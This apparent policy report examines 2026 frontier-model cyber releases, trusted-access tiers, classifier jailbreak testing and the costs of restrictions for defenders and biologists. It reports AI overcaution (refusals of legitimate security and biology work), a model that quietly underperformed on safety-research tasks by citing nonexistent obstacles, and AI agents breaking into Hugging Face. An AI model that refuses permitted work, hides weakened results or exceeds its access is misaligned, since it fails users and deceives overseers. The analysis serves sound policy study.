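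OpenAI's outside testers reported no comparable success with Astra. Four private firms, which could see which layer had blocked each attempt, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria include whether the model can still do the work after the jailbreak, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is little use to an attacker. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

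The number of jailbreaks found in a model is a poor measure of danger, because some give an attacker almost no help. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak's severity from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would get a 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

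Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is enough to discourage most criminals, but perhaps not a well-funded team, so protection also depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and responds to a successful attack. After the jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

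## Who gets the less restricted versions?

Developers give the less restricted versions mainly to security professionals who can prove who they are and what work they do. A classifier can't verify who is asking, so it has to apply the same blocks to everyone. Trusted access programmes let a developer relax those blocks for users it has verified.

### How a customer gets in

A firm of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it, can apply to have Claude block fewer of its requests. An administrator applies for the whole firm. According to Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, the administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.

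The firm also needs evidence that security testing is its real business. It can show a testing accreditation or public credit for a software flaw it recently reported. A small firm with neither can show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises its services, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. A company that tests its own systems must confirm that someone with authority over them approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

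Next, the firm formally states that it protects its accounts. For offensive work, its staff must use company-controlled devices and a login method that a fake website can't capture. The firm must also run background checks and limit where its computers can connect. Anthropic relies partly on the firm's word for this.

Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to test clients' systems, and the clients may see only finished reports that its staff have reviewed. If clients could prompt the model themselves, people Anthropic had never vetted would be using the less restricted version.

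After admitting a firm, Anthropic keeps records of the firm's use. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and people review the flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove a firm that serves customers without approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to the organisations in Project Glasswing and a few dozen others. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) put the total at around 40, including 12 Glasswing members, while later reports put it at about 50. The later reports may have counted the 12 in addition to the 40.

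In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) notes that new members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that a wider release would need strong and precise safeguards, which it believed no developer had yet built.

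Anthropic also ran an earlier version of the Cyber Verification Program, which was free and open to applications but covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. The public version of Claude Opus 5 could search source code for flaws but blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. Program members could get a less restricted version, according to SecurityWeek. In the summer of 2026, a security team outside Glasswing could therefore apply for fewer blocks, but not on Anthropic's strongest hacking model.

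In August, Anthropic promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that access to Mythos-class models would follow. It merged the two programmes on October 6. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, each with access to Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a customer's tier determines which blocks apply rather than which models are available.

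| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Testing firms, and company or government teams that attack their own systems to find weaknesses | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, aircraft systems and transfers between banks |
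| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Also penetration testing and writing exploits | Also testing critical systems and studying the most severe techniques |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Deploying ransomware, testing high-risk safety systems, other acts that could cause physical harm or wide disruption | The fewest hacking requests |
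| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and attacks that overload a service to take it offline. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't qualify an applicant by itself, because most operators need help with defence and can get it in the lowest tier. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier without new approval for the models they already used, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*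 (2026) and Anthropic's guide.

Anthropic calls the review a collaboration and doesn't say whether officials can veto an applicant. The review is useful because a government may know that a company is a front for criminals or a foreign intelligence service. It also gives one government influence over which foreign banks and power companies can use these tools. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

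Anthropic may turn away some organisations even if they are honest about their work. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risk that an applicant might pass the capability on to others, or that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

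Many of the organisations with the most to protect have too few staff to make use of a powerful model. On October 8, Anthropic launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that gives these organisations on-site engineers and research on attackers as well as the models (Anthropic, 2026).

### What Anthropic's test of the tiers shows

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, the set of long attacks that Irregular also used on Astra. At each setting, the model made five attempts at each of ten challenges, for 50 runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives the results:

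| Setting | Runs with a block | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the programme | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, a condition Anthropic treats as equivalent to Specialized Access. The Red Team rate was 68%, so the remaining safeguards had essentially no effect on the model's success rate on these tasks.

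A red team can use the model's full skill on this kind of attack, while a Defense customer usually can't. However, four of the 50 Defense runs completed a whole attack without being blocked. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the uncertainty is larger if the five attempts at each challenge tend to have the same result.

With ordinary customers' access, the classifier stopped every run at the first prompt, presumably because it recognised the attack from the opening request. This is weak evidence about how it would handle an attacker who disguised the goal or split up the work.

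The test also provides no evidence that the blocks left in the Red Team tier work. The tier should still block actions such as deploying ransomware, but it blocked nothing in these runs, either because none of the challenges involved prohibited actions or because the safeguards missed them.

ETV Bharat reports that the results made Anthropic confident it could safely share advanced skills with more defenders, but they support the narrower claim that the settings give each group roughly the intended access. No customers took part, so the test can't show how often approved users would misuse the model. It does show that a dishonest user with Red Team Access would have a model that completes about two-thirds of these attacks without interruption.

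### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI was already moving towards tiers in December 2025, when it planned to give only known groups its latest models for security work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. By May 2026, it had a standard version of GPT-5.5, a version with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”*.

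On August 10, OpenAI reorganised this access into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue as a starting point for most defenders. Blue customers get general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen hacking requests. Red customers can use models OpenAI trained specifically for security research. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the change came days after OpenAI delayed Astra, and that many defenders had been running into frequent refusals.

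OpenAI measured the difference by counting how often its models completed a set of advanced requests instead of refusing them. The requests included building exploit chains, getting past a login and gaining extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

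Blue barely changes the figure because it removes the outer filters but not Sol's training to refuse. In one example, OpenAI asked for a Mac program that gets round the system's password prompts and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Someone with those cookies can sometimes enter another person's accounts without a password. Sol refused with or without Blue, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

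Blue could still be useful despite the 2.0% figure, because OpenAI chose requests at the offensive end of security work. Blue is meant for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking that a patch works. The 95.0% measures how often the model complies rather than how often it succeeds, and the same model solved under a third of ExploitGym's tasks.

Anthropic gives its upper-tier customers the same models as everyone else, with different filters, while OpenAI gives its Red customers a different model. Anthropic can move a customer between tiers by changing a setting, but this doesn't remove any tendency to refuse that it trained into the model. OpenAI can train that tendency away and add specialist skill, but the resulting model would be more dangerous if misused.

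OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires legal attestations, and restricts and monitors customers' use. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says the specialist models need separate approval, so developers can't select one from an ordinary account.

On November 5, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Cyber within a trusted access programme. Selected Red customers got it first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. CNA reports that OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer the same day.

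OpenAI added identity and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber. It also added monitoring for misaligned actions and made the model check in with the company more often during high-risk work, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Customers can still opt out of letting OpenAI train future models on their usage. NewsBricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* reports that the model carried out 96% of exploit-building requests and 97% of authorised red-teaming requests, so these customers get few refusals.

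A model given to a vetted customer can still attack the wrong computer. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the permitted scope 99.93% of the time without special instructions and 100% of the time with them, according to ETV Bharat. GPT-5.6-Cyber did so 94.49% of the time without instructions, so the failure rate fell from about 1 in 18 tests to about 1 in 1,400. Real networks, however, have unclear boundaries and surprises that a test may lack. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and to use a review feature that can block risky actions.

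### Access for biologists

Anthropic keeps its safeguards for research biology on in all three of its tiers, even for an organisation that the US government has helped to vet. Its safety policy includes exemptions for trusted users in its protections against biological weapons, so it could in principle treat vetted scientists differently. But the most visible change in biology in 2026, the retrained classifier on Fable 5, applied to everyone. Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers, like Anthropic's, are for security work.

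Part of the reason is that permission counts for more in cybersecurity than in biology. A bank can agree to an attack on its own computers, and if the test goes wrong, most of the damage falls on the bank and its customers. A laboratory working with a virus can't give permission on behalf of everyone who might catch it.

Expertise is also less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity. A doctorate and a university post show that an applicant can do the work, but also that they could make unusually good use of dangerous advice. A skilled hacker could too, but defenders can often patch the flaws a hacker finds, while a method for making a biological virus more dangerous can stay useful for decades.

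A model's use may be easier to monitor in cybersecurity than in biology. When a model attacks a network, the developer's records may show which systems it tried to enter and what it did there. But the developer can't see what a biologist does in a laboratory with the model's answer.

These are reasons to vet scientists more strictly, but they don't justify refusing all of them. Many universities and companies already review experiments with dangerous pathogens before the work starts. A developer could ask for proof of that approval and then unlock only the topics the project needs. This would take more staff time per applicant than Defense Access and serve a smaller market.

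### Stolen accounts, false credentials and insiders

The more accounts a programme has, the more likely it is that at least one falls into the wrong hands. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

where n is the number of accounts. For 200 accounts it is about 18%, and for 5,000 it is over 99%. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, so it has to plan for some failures of vetting. The tiers help here, because developers can approve many people for defensive work while keeping the most dangerous skills to far fewer accounts.

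Thieves can get in with a stolen password or API key, a string of characters that lets a program use the model without a person logging in. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, small physical devices that don't work on fake copies of a website, so tricking someone into revealing a password is no longer enough.

Anthropic makes members of its Defense tier replace their API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one. From December 15, it will ban long-lived keys in that tier and require logins that resist phishing websites. Its rules for the two higher tiers are less clear. Anthropic asks applicants to replace their keys every seven days in one part of its guide, but requires them to turn keys off in another. Neither replacing keys nor turning them off stops malware on an employee's computer from using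 the model after the employee logs in. This is one reason Anthropic requires managed devices with malware protection for Specialized Access.

Photo checks and public registries should catch a crude impostor, but a patient criminal could register a real company, wait a year, hire two certified testers who suspect nothing and find a small client. A foreign intelligence service could do this easily. Models are also making flaws easier to find, so public credit for finding one is becoming weaker evidence. An applicant might earn it with help from a model that anyone can download. Meeting Anthropic's evidence requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can still refuse a company that looks suspicious.

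Insiders are harder to stop because their credentials are real. In the higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, limits the number of users and restricts access to the team named in the application. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all of its workspaces there lose access until it removes the extra users. These rules reduce the number of people who could misuse the model, but a tester attacking a server without permission may type the same requests as one doing an authorised job.

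Records of past use can help investigators tell the two apart, for example by showing that the target did not belong to anyone on the client list. But some Fable and Mythos customers are exempt from data retention, and the exemption also covers their internal work in the programme. For now, Anthropic will therefore have less evidence if an insider at one of those organisations misuses the model.

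## What do the restrictions cost legitimate users?

Because of the restrictions, legitimate users have requests refused, wait days for approval and give up some of their privacy. Each block stops some attackers and some defenders. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how many there are of each, how much each would gain from the model, and what other tools they could use.

In an invented example, a block stops 10 attackers, each of whom would have done $2 million more damage with the model than without it. It also costs 10,000 defenders $1,000 worth of work each. The block therefore prevents $20 million of damage at a cost of $10 million. If a free model gave the attackers three-quarters of the same help, the block would prevent only $5 million of damage, which is less than it costs the defenders. But if defenders could use the free model equally well, their loss would shrink to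 $2.5 million and the block would be worthwhile again. An alternative tool therefore weakens the case for a block only if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### What defenders gain from access

The largest count of flaws comes from Project Glasswing, whose partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic found about 5,500 more by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total are rated high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico (2026) reports that the partners' data came from only 33 organisations and that the true number of flaws could be at least five times higher.

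The higher estimate is weakly supported. Anthropic had about 200 partners, roughly six times the 33 that reported, so multiplying by five assumes that the others found nearly as much on average. But most partners joined in June and had less time to look. There was also no comparison group, so the totals don't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found with ordinary tools or a public model.

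Access seemed to change how some partners worked. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. At a partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. These examples show what access can do, but Anthropic chose them, so they may not reflect a typical partner's results.

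OpenAI's work with GPT-6 Cyber gives a better idea of what legitimate users lose under the restrictions. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says it cost $1.2 million to find, confirm and write patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws. That is about $1,279 for each working exploit, while the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for one of the same kind, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A prize isn't the same as a cost, but the gap is large. Low costs also help attackers, who may need only one exploit.

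People outside large companies can also find serious flaws. Max Justicz, a robotics executive who works on security as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine code in which he had found a flaw years earlier. He had access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders. Within two hours, the model found a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, Fernholz reported in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* The software's maintainers fixed it after Justicz told them.

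### Why a found flaw is not a fixed flaw

By October, developers had released about 9,300 patches for the Glasswing flaws, about 7% of the number of flaws counted. One patch can fix several flaws, so the share fixed may be higher. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had a similar backlog. By June they had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws disclosed to them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

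Part of the delay comes from having a person check what the model found. A researcher quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* hadn't reported several hundred possible Linux bugs because he hadn't yet confirmed them and didn't want to send maintainers "potential slop". OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* that frontier models produce many false positives, which can add to the backlog. In that project, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every report by hand, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity before sending anything on.

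Even a valid report takes work to handle. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) describes this work from his experience as a developer of Gentoo, another version of Linux. Maintainers have to judge how much a flaw matters, which depends on how people use the software, and check whether a proposed fix breaks something else. Even if they decide that a report is far-fetched, the flaw may already have a high severity score in a public catalogue, and users' security scanners then flag the software until someone changes the code.

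Reports disagree on how many of GPT-6 Cyber's findings have been fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the software's owners had patched everything. But Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux* (2026) counts 61 of the 948 Linux flaws as fixed after ten days, with patches for another 43 waiting. It also reports over 60 fixes for the Firefox findings. The lower figure is more believable for Linux, because patching everything would have required maintainers to review hundreds of changes in days.

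A fix in the main version of a program still has to reach the computers that run it. In October, Linux maintainers fixed a flaw, reported by Anthropic, that could let an attacker take control of some servers over the internet without logging in. At the end of the month, Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable. Hackaday reports that a researcher found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and saw that other people were apparently scanning for the flaw.

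Many website owners don't install fixes even when they can. After the makers of PHP, a language that runs many websites, fixed a serious flaw on October 21, the internet data company IPinfo tracked 87,865 sites that hadn't updated. Where a hosting company handled updates, 96% of sites showed a fixed version within two days. Where owners updated their own cloud servers, 13% did within two days and 23% within two weeks, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026). Some of the remaining servers may have had a fix that didn't change the version number, though IPinfo tried to exclude them.

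Delay matters more now because attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its fix. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues into working exploits, so projects can no longer rely on keeping a flaw secret while they prepare a release (InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026)). Finding and fixing a flaw can therefore put people who are slow to update at greater risk for a while.

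The raw counts also exaggerate how much danger defenders remove. Between January and mid-November 2026, about 95,000 flaws entered the public catalogue, but only about 200 joined the US government's list of flaws known to be used in attacks, according to the next edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). That list misses attacks nobody has noticed. Still, a small company would probably gain more from fixing those 200 quickly than from using a powerful model to find new ones.

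Maintainers may be starting to catch up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing on November 8 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". For now, wider access probably helps most when it goes to people who can also fix the software, because others mainly add reports for maintainers to handle.

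### Refusals in ordinary work and emergencies

When Fable 5 came out in June, security researchers complained that it refused harmless work. One wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*). Some of these users may have received answers from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of refusals, but they still didn't get the model they had chosen.

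The complaints continued into November with techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), in which an engineer recounts asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic says its public models can find flaws in source code the user owns and patch known ones, so the block was probably a false alarm. The engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to use against his service. That question is closer to the exploit writing that Anthropic means to block, although he needed the answer to protect his customers.

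People have also run into blocks when studying devices they own. One user claimed that OpenAI banned their account after they used Codex, its programming tool, to examine the software in Samsung televisions. Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied that such work alone shouldn't lead to a ban, and that the blocks were largely accidental and would be fixed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* also describes Matt Brown, a security consultant who was investing in other models because of such restrictions. He used an open-weight model to find hidden Bluetooth commands in his propane tank's gas monitor.

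These stories show that wrongful refusals happen, but not how often. People seldom write a blog post about a request that worked.

A refusal can do the most damage during an attack. In the autumn, hackers stole the keys that OpenCode, an open-source programming project, used for services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack lasted two days. Frontier models helped the team investigate at first, but refused when it tried to upload possibly malicious code. OpenCode had to get less restricted access from OpenAI to continue the investigation, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which relays a report by Axios.

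Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had the same problem when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident (ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*). *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group, argues that organisations need more control over their defensive AI because attackers face no such limits. Applying for trusted access in advance would also help, because a decision can take a few days and the attack on OpenCode lasted only two.

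Approved users can still have complaints. Justicz said OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. That is one user's impression, and confirming it would require running the same tasks before and after the change. Programmers could also lose hours of work if Astra's checks stop a long task that has little to do with security. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI was widening early testing of Astra through Blue in November, including to individual researchers.

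### Who finds it hardest to get access

The blogger techtipsy also complained that he would have to show an ID, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention, without knowing whether Anthropic would approve him. Anthropic needs records to spot misuse, but records of a security team's use may contain private source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who broke into Anthropic's systems.

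Customers already exempt from data retention can keep the exemption for now, but a small firm without one has to accept retention or go without the extra access.

Cost is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion initiative, but it is for people in Daybreak who protect critical infrastructure, so most hobbyists still have to pay for their own usage. Independent researchers also can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, however good their record, so those who test clients' systems have to join or form a company.

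Small firms may get some of the benefit through suppliers. Axios reports that OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks build its models into security products and services for their customers. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it also offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for partners. A hospital with no security researchers would probably get more from a security service built on a model than from direct access to the model. Providing access through suppliers also gives large security companies an advantage over smaller competitors.

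Access outside the United States has been uneven. The June expansion added organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*). Most countries gained no new member. People everywhere benefit when Microsoft or Oracle fixes its products, but a power company abroad also has its own software and network settings, which nobody in the programme will examine. If it wants to test the riskiest parts using Claude with the fewest blocks, the US government will help review its application. It might instead try Google, which now offers vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without hacking blocks through its Fairwind programme.

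### What scientists lose

Biologists have fewer ways around a block, because neither Anthropic's three tiers nor Daybreak's two unlock advanced biology. They also face more wrongful refusals than before. In SecureBio's tests, the rate was 4.7% for Astra, compared with 1% for Sol.

That difference adds up over a project. If each of 20 harmless requests had an independent 4.7% chance of refusal, a scientist would have about a 62% chance of at least one, compared with 18% at Sol's rate. In practice, refusals probably cluster in certain subjects, which an average rate doesn't show. A teacher explaining how cells divide may never see one, while someone studying how a virus enters cells for a vaccine project may see several in a day.

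After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, switches to the weaker model fell by 85%, which suggests that Fable 5's launch settings were much too broad. If the new classifier still catches nearly all the harmful requests that the old one caught, about six in seven of the earlier switches were unnecessary.

How much users lose when they are switched to a weaker model depends on their work. A student with a textbook question probably gets an equally good answer. A gene therapy company that wants help designing a virus shell may need the very skill in which the new model is better, and in that case the block removes most of its reason to upgrade. A team developing a diagnostic test could fall anywhere between these two, and a refusal rate alone doesn't measure how much time the team loses.

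Astra sometimes failed AI safety researchers without refusing their requests. After complaints in late August, OpenAI tested the model on research tasks with hidden checklists. Astra completed 10% of the checklist items in safety research and 16% in work assessing basic capabilities, according to the Russian outlet Инк. It made simple tasks more complicated, cited obstacles that didn't exist or stopped without explanation. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage, and thought training might have accidentally rewarded the model for quietly avoiding sensitive subjects.

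The two kinds of task may not have been equally hard, so hidden refusals may not explain the whole gap. But even a few hidden refusals can do harm, because a researcher who doesn't know a result was weakened may publish it instead of switching to another tool, as they could after an open refusal.

### Wider access or more caution

Even OpenAI argues for giving more defenders access. When it expanded Daybreak in August, it said it wanted to get frontier models to trusted defenders everywhere before attackers could use similar ones at scale. Security professionals cited by Fernholz, along with techtipsy, add that criminals can already use open-weight models with the refusals removed. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have repeatedly seen someone find a flaw with AI and a different researcher then find it independently, so a flaw that defenders miss may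 not stay hidden for long.

UK AISI's latest test supports caution about lifting the restrictions. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested it without the public version's hacking safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some UK businesses' networks could be compromised. At that cost, an attacker could afford to target many companies if OpenAI removed the safeguards for everyone.

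Justicz's experience supports both sides. He found a serious flaw and helped get it fixed, but he had joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a criminal with a stolen licence might have found the same flaw and kept quiet. Goller favours OpenAI's two tiers because Red gives fewer people access to the most dangerous models, while Blue gives defenders the help that Hugging Face lacked.

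Much of the evidence that the restrictions harm defenders involves attempts to fix their own code or investigate live attacks. Attackers usually gain less from help with these tasks than from finished exploits, so developers have a stronger case for making defensive access quick and cheap than for dropping the checks on exploit writing.

To better measure how the restrictions affect legitimate users, developers could run a large sample of past defensive jobs, including real investigations of attacks, through each version of a model and count the hours lost to blocks. Biologists could run the same kind of test with vaccine, diagnostic and teaching tasks.

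A developer with more qualified applicants than places for a restricted model could admit some at random and compare how quickly the two groups install fixes. Faster fixes among those admitted would greatly strengthen the case for admitting more people. If access only produced more vulnerability reports, the money spent on it would do more good paying maintainers.

The benefit of blocks is harder to measure, because it depends on what attackers can do without the restricted model. The security firm Hacktron tested whether models could adapt an exploit for the October PHP flaw to a new target. Frontier models did it in hours, while the open models it tested failed, according to its *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The test covered only one exploit, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. Repeating it on many flaws every few months would show how much blocks still limit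 attackers. Developers could also publish how many approved accounts they have caught misusing their models, which would help show whether they could safely approve more users.

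## How were the main release decisions of 2026 made?

Developers made the main release decisions of 2026 mostly by judging their test results. A written threshold clearly set the terms of release only for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require this, and blocked more biology on Claude Fable 5 than the policy required. Google gave only a general reason for first releasing Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, to a few partners.

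### Claude Mythos Preview, April 7

The public first heard of the model in March through a data leak, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. Tests showed a large jump in its ability to find and exploit zero-days.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for that skill, but it required the company to publish an analysis of how such a capable model changed its overall view of risk, which Anthropic included in the system card. The company applied its classifiers for known biological weapons, and judged that the risk from novel ones would stay low even if it sold the model to everyone. It rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low, though higher than for earlier models. None of these findings prevented a general release.

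Anthropic wrote in a footnote that withholding the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company separately judged that the skills defenders needed could also speed up attacks if anyone could buy access to the model. It gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic was willing to act on a danger that its policy did not cover. But because it acted outside the policy, it had no written conditions for lifting the restriction. It said it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once new safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and Anthropic would decide for itself how reliable those safeguards had to be.

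### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June 9

Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale 63 days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this with April, when the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The model itself had not become less dangerous, and Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at tasks such as writing exploits.

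Anthropic now protected the model with broad hacking and biology classifiers that outsiders had tried to break. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the classifiers blocked.

Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train new models on it. In September, it temporarily exempted eligible customers from the 30-day retention, which weakened this protection against attacks.

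In biology, Anthropic again did more than its policy required. It judged the model to be below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but still blocked advanced biology uses because it thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

Even with the block, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as higher than for any previous model, though still low. It acknowledged that a determined state with enough resources could have "a significant chance" of getting the unblocked biology skills, for example by stealing the weights. Neither Fable 5's filters nor keeping the model off the market would protect against theft.

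Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt "more confident with our safety guardrails in place". Anthropic also wrote in its launch post that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

Anthropic launched sooner by using filters that blocked more, and biologists had to wait until August for more precise ones. Launching sooner may also have reduced safety. UK AISI was still trying to break the safeguards when sales began, and Anthropic would have known more about how long they could withstand attack if it had waited for the institute to finish.

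Later that month, the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Security teams outside Project Glasswing waited much longer for the version without hacking blocks. In June, Penn told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a wider programme. These teams could first apply on October 6, 119 days after the launch.

By then, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, split between the public and vetted users in the same way. Anthropic said they had the strongest overall hacking skills of any model it had released. In June, it had also announced plans for a separate biology programme, which would give a small number of life scientists the model with its biology and chemistry blocks removed but its hacking blocks still on.

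### GPT-6 Astra, August 7 to September 3

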